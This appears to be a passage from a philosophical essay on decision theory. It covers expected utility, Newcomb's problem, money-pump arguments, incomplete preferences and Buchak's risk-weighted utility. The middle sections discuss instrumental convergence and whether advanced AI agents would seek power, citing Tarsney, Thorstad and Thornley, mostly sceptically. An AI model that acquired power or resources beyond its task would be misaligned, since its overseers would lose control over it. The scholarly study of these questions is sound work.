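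Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids this by weighting each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. The writer can then keep her two columns and use 0.8 in the row for leave and 0.5 in the row for evenings, which gives 0.56 and 0.70 as before. If the chance of finishing in the evenings fell to 0.1, the expected utility of evenings would be 0.46, and leave would correctly rank higher. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions and gives all of them probabilities and utilities, so he doesn't need Savage's impossible acts. But his theorem is weaker than Savage's, because preferences alone no longer determine a single set of probabilities.

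"The probability of finishing given leave" can reflect either the evidence that taking leave provides or the effect it would have. Suppose determined writers are more likely both to ask for leave and to finish, but leave itself doesn't help. Taking leave would then be evidence that she will finish, but wouldn't cause her to. Jeffrey's formula counts that evidence, and he describes expected utility as a measure of how welcome the news of the act would be. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about.

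The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, Jeffrey's formula with money as utility gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. Defenders of taking one box reply that people who do so end up richer. Instrumental rationality as people normally understand it seems to favour the causal theory, because a means has to help bring about its end rather than just be a good sign of it.

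### What the theorems leave open

A person can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything. The writer might choose to write in the evenings because her sister wrote a book that way. As Thoma observes, the theory could be a good standard for judging decisions but a bad method for making them, if people do better with simple rules of thumb. Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, describes the theorems as giving conditions under which we can view an agent's choices *as if* they were those of an instrumentally rational decision maker.

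Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that having preferences as if one maximised expected utility doesn't mean that one actually does. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suddenly acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his old preferences between acts. The theorem would still assign him the same probabilities and utilities, even though they no longer describe his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offers the partial reply that the best explanation of someone's fitting the expected-utility pattern would be that her beliefs and desires really do produce her preferences in that way. That is plausible for a person who fits the pattern, but Meacham and Weisberg point to a large body of experiments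 in which people don't.

The theorems are also compatible with different views about what utility is. Constructivists, as Thoma calls them, think that utilities only summarise preferences. On their view, evenings have the higher expected utility because the writer prefers them, so their utility can't explain her preference. Realists hold that utility is a psychological quantity, which most of them now take to be strength of desire, and that it helps to explain what she prefers. If the quantity were pleasure, as early utilitarians thought, the theory would imply that it is never rational to give up one's own pleasure to help someone else. Modern realists avoid this problem because a person can strongly desire someone else's happiness.

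Realists and constructivists interpret the instruction to maximise expected utility differently. For a realist, the writer could follow it by asking herself how much she wants each outcome and how likely it is. For a constructivist, if her preferences already obey the axioms, she only has to act on them, and if they don't, she has no utility function to maximise. The instruction can therefore only mean that her preferences should obey the axioms. This is why, as Thoma notes, constructivists often regard expected utility theory as a theory of coherent preferences or ends, not of means.

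The realist version sounds more like a theory of instrumental rationality, but the representation theorems do not support it by themselves. A realist has to explain why someone should maximise the *average* satisfaction of her desires and not, say, give extra weight to the worst case. One argument, which Thoma credits to Richard Pettigrew, is that an agent should be guided by her best estimate of her utility, which is supposed to include everything she cares about, and that the best estimate of an unknown quantity is its expected value. The argument is attractive, but someone who cares about avoiding disaster may not agree that she should be guided only by a best estimate.

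Weakness of will shows the difference between the two views more clearly. Suppose the writer decides on evenings but then watches television every night. A theorist could say that television had the highest utility for her each night. Meacham and Weisberg object that a utility which includes every impulse and bad habit is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", which makes it trivial to claim that people maximise it. They give the more ordinary example of people who will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. One can always invent a desire that makes such behaviour optimal. It would be better to say, as a realist can, that something has interfered with these people's pursuit of what they want.

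The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a closely related puzzle. Decision theory appears to prescribe both consistent preferences and a preference for the means to one's ends, and the theorems appear to show that these are the same thing. But preferences can be consistent in many ways, and surely not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's real ends. The writer's nights in front of the television could fit a consistent set of preferences even if she really wants to finish her book.

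Finally, the theorems do not show that the preferences are good. The man who wants to start a nuclear war and the man with the monument to Fries in his garden can both satisfy every axiom.

### Can any behaviour count as maximising?

An example from Amartya Sen shows that whether a person's choices fit a utility function can depend on how a theorist describes the outcomes. A polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. When his host adds a large slice to the plate, he takes the medium one. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, he seems to prefer small to medium and also medium to small, and no utility function over slices fits both choices.

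A theorist can make his preferences consistent by saying that he cares about manners as well as cake, so that taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is a different outcome from taking it when a larger one is available. But the same move also works on circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Thoma explains that the preferences are no longer circular if we call the first a "a when the alternative is b" and the second "a when the alternative is c". In the extreme case, one could describe every outcome so fully that it never occurs twice, and give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. A man who throws himself down the stairs while trying to reach the top would then be maximising utility. If theorists can describe outcomes as specifically as they like, the axioms don't restrict what anyone does.

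There are good reasons to describe outcomes in detail, though. James Joyce, a philosopher who extended Jeffrey's theory, says that a description is incomplete if it omits anything that would change how much the agent likes the outcome. The writer's "book alone" leaves out whether the book is any good and whether her savings lasted. Savage distinguished the "grand world" problem, which includes everything that matters to the agent, from the "small world" problems that people actually solve. Joyce thinks the writer is rational to use her small table to the extent that she is justified in believing the full one would give the same answer.

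To solve the emptiness problem, John Broome lets a theorist treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care about politeness, so the guest's two medium slices are different outcomes. If a man wanted cake a on the left of the table and cake b on the right, for no further reason, the rule would not let the theorist distinguish outcomes by the cakes' positions, and his preferences would remain inconsistent. Philip Pettit has a more permissive rule, under which outcomes differ if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring about a quality involves more than preferring outcomes that have it.

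Broome's rule works, but with it the axioms rule out behaviour only with the help of a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Decision theory was supposed to take preferences as given, without that judgement. Pettit's rule would probably suit a defender of the theory's neutrality better, but it relies on facts about what people care about that cannot be inferred from their choices, which is awkward for a constructivist.

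More detailed descriptions also create pairs of options that nobody could choose between. The guest cannot choose between "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when there is a larger one", because the plate either has a larger slice or it doesn't. Completeness still requires him to rank them. Broome calls such rankings impractical preferences, and they are a problem for anyone who thinks a preference is just a disposition to choose.

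The right amount of detail may depend on what the theory is for. Buchak (2009) reviews José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which argues that no single version of decision theory can guide, assess and explain people's choices. One of his examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies, most prefer the gamble. A theorist assessing these people should treat each pair of equivalent descriptions as one outcome and conclude that their preferences are inconsistent, but to explain their choices she has to treat the descriptions separately, because the wording made the difference.

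Bermúdez thinks that Broome's rule helps with explanation but not with assessment, because to apply it one must already know which preferences are rational, and the assessment was meant to find that out. He also claims that the three uses depend on one another, so a theory that fails at one fails at all of them. Buchak finds the incompatibility mostly convincing but doubts this last claim. She thinks one can assess how well an agent has set up her decision problem even if the agent could not have used decision theory to set it up. This seems right, since someone could fairly criticise the writer for overlooking the state in which a year is too short, even if her own table could not have revealed the omission.

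Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a different approach to the problem that any behaviour fits some goal. They ask how much more likely the behaviour is for an agent with a goal than for one without. They work with policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. One version of their measure takes the probability of getting a policy by choosing a random goal and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, and divides this by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. They trained a classifier to estimate such ratios in environments with ten situations and four actions. The policies it rated as more goal-directed tended to stay in one place less and reach more situations. These are toy environments, but the measure at least allows some behaviour to count as not maximising anything.

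### Predicting maximisers with unknown goals

Even if utility can represent almost any goal, Bostrom and others argue that we can predict some of what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. They claim that some things, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them. They call this instrumental convergence, and it is central to the worry that advanced AI systems might seek power over people. Tarsney (2025) tests the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using the decision theory described above.

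Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of gambles that it could bring about by choosing suitably from there on. The agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will go on maximising, so it moves to the position whose best gamble has the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance of its goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, subject to three conditions:

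- Symmetry: swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change the probability of a utility function, so no outcome is a likelier favourite than any other.
- Regularity: every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
- Non-uniformity: the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

He then asks whether such an agent is likely to choose the more powerful of two positions, and defines "more powerful" in four ways.

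| X gives more power than Y if… | A random agent choosing between X and Y |
|---|---|
| X offers every gamble that Y offers, and others | Is more likely to choose X |
| X offers every gamble that Y offers and extends beyond them in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers all of Y's gambles and others, once outcomes in Y's gambles swap places | Is at least as likely to choose X |
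| X extends beyond Y's gambles in every direction, once outcomes in Y's gambles swap places | Is more likely to choose X |

To see the reasoning behind the top row, suppose the writer's employer lets her decide about leave in March instead of January, with no downside to waiting. She can still do everything she could have done before, so the offer can't lower the expected utility of her best plan, and for some utility functions the offer raises it. A stranger who knows nothing about her tastes can therefore predict that she is more likely than not to accept. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival and free information. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and an agent that receives free information can always ignore it.

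When the positions offer different outcomes, the prediction depends mainly on treating those outcomes symmetrically. Suppose X lets an agent choose between a finished book and a full income, and Y leads only to a restful year. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent chooses X two times out of three, ignoring ties. The prediction would fail if we knew that most agents of this kind loved rest.

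Even with these assumptions, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position agents usually choose depends on whether they are easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals.

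Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true but may not predict much, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He thinks it is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which he defines as being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would want such power unless getting it required great sacrifices or their prospects were already excellent. Convergence may predict little about what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it rules out a quiet private life.

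The description of outcomes matters here too. Tarsney admits that absolute power is arguably impossible if the descriptions are detailed enough. If an outcome includes how the agent got there, an agent that seizes power by force can no longer bring about "a cure for cancer, with nobody coerced". The powerful position no longer offers every outcome the modest one did, so the simplest argument for choosing power fails.

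Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point without the mathematics. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims: that something would help agents with many different goals, that those agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the usual arguments don't establish the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two.

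Tarsney acknowledges that some agents may be averse to seeking power, but argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think it just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. We then couldn't predict with certainty that an agent would seek power, but it could still be more likely than not. This argument again depends on symmetry, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. Thorstad thinks that training on human language makes them far from it. When he asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it answered that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, but it is still evidence about goals, and Tarsney's theorems are designed to use no such evidence.

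## Must a rational agent's preferences obey the axioms?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms appear to demand more of an agent than taking suitable means to her ends. She must rank every pair of options, avoid circular rankings, and, when comparing two gambles, ignore whatever they have in common. Defenders of the axioms reply that people who violate them will sometimes defeat their own ends, so obeying the axioms is part of taking suitable means.

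Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the fullest defence of this kind. A money-pump argument describes a possible situation in which someone who violates an axiom, but is otherwise rational, pays for something she could have kept for free. She does so even though she knew every offer in advance.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The oldest example of cyclic preferences dates from 1955. A dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs him only $500 in salary. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

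He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

This works only if the candidate would give up some money, or something else he minds losing, for each contract he prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up at least a tiny amount to get it.

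The candidate also has to be short-sighted. If he knew the dean's whole scheme, he would realise that once he had B he would pay to get A back. Exchanging C for B would therefore leave him with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he would buy C and stop.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a scheme that exploits him anyway. The dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation.

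| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep A | A, less $20 | He gets offer 2 |
| 2. Exchange A for B, free | B | He gets offer 3 |
| 3. Exchange A for C, free | C | He keeps A |

The candidate reasons backwards. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers C to A. So at offer 2 he would be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At offer 1 he is therefore choosing between B and A less $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

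A weakness of ordinary backward reasoning is that it requires people to trust their own future rationality even after they have made a mistake. This scheme avoids the problem because the candidate accepts the first offer and then faces no more choices. If small changes in wealth don't affect his preferences, a longer version of the scheme can cost him over a million dollars.

The candidate might object that "A less $20, when I could have had A for free" is a different outcome from "A less $20", and that he likes it less than B. If every such distinction counted, no behaviour would violate the axioms, as with the guest and his slices of cake. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. Like Broome's rule, this test relies on a judgement about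 which preferences are reasonable.

He also assumes that only the options still open to a person should affect her choice. And he assumes that a merely possible pump is enough to show that preferences are irrational, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether she happens to meet such a dean.

Some critics think money-pump arguments prove too much, because an infinite series of offers seems to exploit even someone with ordinary preferences. Each offer adds to her winnings, but if she accepts them all, she has to return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all, because if it did, she would foresee the fee and refuse the first offer.

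Cyclic preferences also cause a more basic problem, even without a series of trades. If the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and tells the candidate to take one, he will prefer another to whichever one he takes. Someone who knew all his preferences couldn't tell him which contract would best satisfy them. This is perhaps the better reason to regard cycles as a failure of means-end rationality, since it doesn't depend on assumptions about foresight or future choices.

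Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference, but Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump works only against such cycles. Suppose a man can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. If he cares only about taste, he is indifferent within the first two pairs. His preferences violate Transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preference.

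Gustafsson turns such preferences into a cycle with gambles. Suppose someone draws one of three tickets to decide how many lumps the man gets.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble Y | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble Z | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

X is better than Y if ticket 1 comes up, and he is indifferent between them on the other tickets. In the same way, Y is better than Z on ticket 3, and Z is better than X on ticket 2. If he always prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, he prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and the dean can money-pump him. But if the tickets are equally likely, all three gambles give him the same chance of each cup, so a defender of the coffee drinker could reasonably reject the principle that he should have these preferences.

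### Careers that are hard to compare

Suppose a writer has to choose between a promotion in her current job and becoming a full-time novelist. After careful thought, she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a slight improvement to either option would make her prefer it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates this with two pots that each contain ten $1 bills. Someone who is indifferent between them will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. But the writer isn't indifferent, because adding £500 a year to the promotion doesn't make her prefer it to being a novelist, even though she prefers the promotion with the £500 to the promotion without it.

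This is the small-improvement argument. It suggests that she has a preferential gap, meaning that she doesn't prefer either career but isn't indifferent between them. The completeness axiom forbids such gaps. She will still have to choose, but as Thornley notes, someone who chooses arbitrarily needn't be indifferent.

Gustafsson interprets a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. Completeness then requires only a method for producing rankings, as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. It doesn't require the impossible task of forming an opinion about every pair of options. The writer needn't have compared careers she has never thought about, but she has compared these two and still has no ranking.

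This may not get her into trouble. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that arguments of this type need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the person's ranking is complete. If the writer's ranking were complete, she would have to be indifferent between being a novelist and either version of the promotion while preferring one version to the other, which violates Transitivity. But if her ranking has a gap, she can choose an option as long as she prefers no other to it.

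A money pump for incomplete preferences is meant to show that she can still end up worse off. She has the promotion, and someone offers to swap it for the novelist's life. She prefers neither, so she might accept. Someone then offers to swap the novelist's life for the promotion at £500 a year less. Again she prefers neither, so she might accept, and she would end up with a worse version of what she started with.

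But nothing in her preferences makes her accept either offer. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the original promotion, she would then refuse the worse one.

He also proves that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if she knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she has given up A and now has to choose between B and C. Because she foresaw this choice, she would have given up A only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she liked even less than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so she wouldn't have given up A.

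Gustafsson accepts that the two-step pump is a poor way to exploit her, because she might stop at the novelist's life. His own pump is meant to force her to lose. She has the promotion and knows that she will get up to four offers, which end once she accepts one. He reasons backward from the last offer.

| Offer | What she would do |
|---|---|
| 4. Novelist's life, less £500 | She prefers neither this nor the promotion, so she might choose either |
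| 3. Novelist's life | She accepts, because refusing might get her the same life with £500 less and can't get her anything she prefers |
| 2. Promotion, less £1,000 | She prefers neither this nor the novelist's life she would otherwise take, so she might choose either |
| 1. Promotion, less £500 | She accepts, because refusing might cost her £1,000 and can't get her anything she prefers |

So she pays £500 for a promotion she could have kept for nothing. The argument relies on a principle of precaution, according to which she shouldn't take a path that might turn out worse and can't turn out better.

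Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. If she refuses the promotion at £500 less, the policy stops her from later taking it at £1,000 less. If she refuses the novelist's life, it stops her from later taking that life at £500 less. So she can safely refuse the first offer, and she will end up with either the promotion or the novelist's life at no cost.

Gustafsson thinks this kind of reply gives too much weight to the past. By the time the agent gets offer 4, the better version of the novelist's life is no longer available, so having refused it is a sunk cost. If she doesn't prefer the promotion to the worse version, it is hard to see why taking the worse version would be irrational. He says that precaution applies even if she is certain she will later refuse.

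He may be right that accepting offer 4 wouldn't be irrational, but Thornley's argument requires only that she may rationally refuse it and can predict that she will. A habit that prevents losses and never makes her act against a preference seems a good means to her ends. Under the precaution principle, she would have to pay £500 to avoid a danger that she knows how to avoid for nothing.

A person who follows the policy may behave as if she had complete preferences within a single series of offers, but she needn't do so across several. She might choose being a novelist over the promotion with £500 added on one occasion, and choose the plain promotion over being a novelist on another. No single utility function fits both choices if she also prefers the better-paid promotion to the plain one.

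### Are there any coherence theorems?

The dispute over completeness matters to people who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. According to an argument that has circulated among AI safety researchers for well over a decade, "coherence theorems" show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument concludes that sufficiently advanced systems will be expected-utility maximisers, since they won't choose dominated strategies.

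Thornley goes through the theorems that people have cited and finds that none of them says this:

- The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey say nothing about whether agents that violate the axioms choose dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that people can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss if their credences violate the laws of probability. They put no limits on preferences.
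- Cox's theorem also concerns only degrees of belief.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It says, roughly, that a policy avoids them only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments are meant to establish the right conclusion, but they rely on assumptions about rational choice that people can deny, so they aren't theorems. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity and for the full versions of Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness, so Thornley concludes that if Completeness fails, money-pump arguments haven't established the other axioms either.

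That is true of the axioms in the form the theorems need, but some weaker principles survive. Gustafsson doesn't use Completeness in his money pump against cyclic preferences, or in his defence of a weak form of Independence, which says only that mixing the same third option into two others shouldn't *reverse* a preference between them.

His case for Continuity is the weakest, as he acknowledges. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. He shows that someone with such preferences would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small chance of the worst outcome. This looks extravagant, but it isn't strictly a money pump, because her money does remove a risk. If she thinks death is infinitely worse than missing a candy bar, she may find the price reasonable.

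Tarsney's results about power assume that agents maximise expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption about what instrumental rationality is. One possible justification is that training and other kinds of optimisation will penalise sure losses and so eliminate agents that don't maximise expected utility. He is sceptical of that too. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows Thornley's policy suffers no sure losses, so there would be nothing to penalise.

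Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory. They also argue that the theory is insufficient for rational agency because it doesn't explain how reasons shape preferences or determine which preferences are acceptable. People construct many of their preferences from values they may have no settled way to trade off, and representing those preferences with a single utility number hides this.

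One alternative is to give each option several numbers instead of one. For example, a model of the writer might score the promotion 0.80 for security and 0.30 for fulfilment, and the novelist's life 0.30 and 0.90. One option ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something. An extra £500 might raise the promotion's security score to 0.81. The improved promotion would then rank above the original, but still neither above nor below the novelist's life, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

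Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that engineers can build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent but not coherent enough overall for a utility function to represent. If that is possible, maximising utility is one way to design an agent among others, and anyone predicting a system's behaviour needs to know whether it was designed or trained to do so.

### The Allais choices

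Independence has faced a different kind of challenge since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate it. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
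| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

L1 gives one million for certain. L2 gives a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 gives an 11% chance of one million and an 89% chance of nothing. L4 gives a 10% chance of five million and a 90% chance of nothing.

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. They don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have a million for certain, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they would rather try for the larger prize. Yet tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4. On the other eleven tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. According to Independence, tickets that pay the same in both lotteries shouldn't affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should prefer L3 to L4.

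No assignment of utilities to the three prizes fits the common preferences. Preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), once we subtract the term that L1 and L2 share. Preferring L4 to L3 requires the reverse inequality.

A defender of expected utility can say that the prizes are incompletely described. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million might be much worse than getting nothing in L4, where that outcome was likely from the start. Suppose the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2, but regret lowers the utility of getting nothing in L2 to −10. L2 then has an expected utility of 0.99, just below the 1 of L1. This is a good explanation of the preferences of someone who would feel that regret. But a person might have the same preferences without expecting to feel any regret, just because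 she wants to be sure of getting something.

In the early 1960s Daniel Ellsberg described another common violation, which is a problem for Savage's way of inferring credences from bets. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather stake $100 on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather stake it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. They seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones, and no assignment of probabilities to the colors fits both preferences.

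### Buchak's theory of risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends the Allais preferences without bringing in regret. Her formula starts with a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

- x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the possible outcomes, from worst to best.
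- p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better, p₃ the probability of getting x₃ or something better, and so on.
- r is the agent's risk function. It never falls as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value, so the agent gives more weight to how badly things could go. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million, the Allais gambles come out as follows:

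| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| L3 | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

Expected utility is higher for the gamble on five million in both pairs. The risk-weighted formula ranks L1 above L2 and L4 above L3, as many people do.

Buchak regards this as part of instrumental rationality. On her view, people's utilities and credences don't settle whether they should secure something moderately good or try for something better. Suppose the writer can accept a modest publishing contract with a utility of 0.5, or refuse it and hold an auction that gives her a 60% chance of a contract with a utility of 1 and otherwise nothing. The auction has the higher expected utility, 0.6 compared with 0.5. With r(p) = p², however, the auction's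 value is only 0.36, so she should take the modest contract. Buchak thinks two writers who want the same things equally strongly and agree about the odds can reasonably choose differently, because they differ about how to pursue their ends under risk.

This requires a measure of utility that doesn't already assume expected-utility maximisation. If we define the modest contract's utility by the gamble the writer finds equally good, as von Neumann and Morgenstern do, any caution she has is already included in that utility. Realists, who treat utility as strength of desire, can therefore accept Buchak's claim more easily than constructivists can.

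### Can a cautious agent avoid sure losses?

Gustafsson has a pump for people with the Allais preferences. Suppose a woman has a ticket that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. She knows that the following will happen:

1. Before the toss, a dealer offers to leave her alone for $100.
2. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he offers to exchange L3 for L4 for $200.
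3. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, he offers to exchange L2 for L1 for $200.

She would accept either exchange, since $200 is trivial compared with these prizes. So if she refuses to pay $100 now, she will in effect have a coin toss between L4 and L1, less $200. This gives her a 5% chance of five million, a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of nothing, exactly the same chances as her original ticket. The exchanges would cost her $200 without improving her prospects, so she pays $100 to avoid them, even though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

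Buchak can't escape the argument by denying that the same chances for less money are worse, because her own theory implies that they are. She could say instead that the woman has made no mistake about means. Before the toss, the woman can't make her later self refuse the exchanges, so paying $100 is the best thing she can do. Gustafsson cites Buchak among those who have replied to money pumps in this way. He agrees that the payment is rational given the woman's preferences, but he blames the preferences, because they stop her from keeping the ticket. Some philosophers think she could resolve to refuse and stick to it, but that depends on whether a plan can give her a reason to act against her later preferences.

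The online essay *Money pumping* sketches a proof that someone who obeys Independence can't be pumped with certainty by trades before and after a draw. If she exchanges one lottery for another that she prefers, Independence implies that at least one result of the draw leaves her with something better than she would have had. If that result occurs, the dealer can't get her back to where she started with a trade she would accept. This is an advantage in dealing with such traders, but it doesn't by itself show that people without it are irrational.

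Thoma argues that pumps like the one with the coin conflate two standards of success. A person meets the first if at each moment she brings about what she then most prefers among the options still open. She meets the second if she follows the plan that was best by her preferences at the start. The woman who exchanges L2 for L1 meets the first standard but fails the second. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't undermine the pump, because both standards are plausible and expected-utility maximisers can always meet both. If her preferences force her to violate one, he thinks she is irrational.

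That reply works only if means-end rationality includes both standards, and Buchak's defenders can deny that it does. The candidate with cyclic preferences fails even when he has all three contracts in front of him, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. The cautious woman never has that trouble, because her risk-weighted values rank any set of gambles and she can always choose one that she ranks at least as high as any other. Her difficulty arises only because, before the toss, she wants her later self to choose differently from how she will want to choose after it. Calling this a mistake about means assumes that a rational agent's preferences must fit together over time as well as at each moment, and the instruction to take suitable means to one's ends doesn't obviously include that.

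## What should an agent do when it cannot work out the best option?

Decision theory compares the options in a table, but someone has to fill it in first. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, uses the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts have only six outcomes, and he can consider all of them.

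Savage thought his theory suited small-world problems like this one. It requires the agent to follow the proverb "Look before you leap" by considering every policy in advance and committing to one. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to demand this of someone planning a whole life, and admitted that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world large if an agent can't always look before it leaps.

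### Why nobody can finish the table

Suppose the writer's year depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether her manager grants leave and whether the archive answers her letters. That gives 1,024 possible states. If she could respond to each state in either of two ways, she would have 2^1,024 policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. Pollock calculates in *Against Optimality* that an agent that notices only 300 such facts has to plan for about 10^90 situations, which is more than his estimate of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe.

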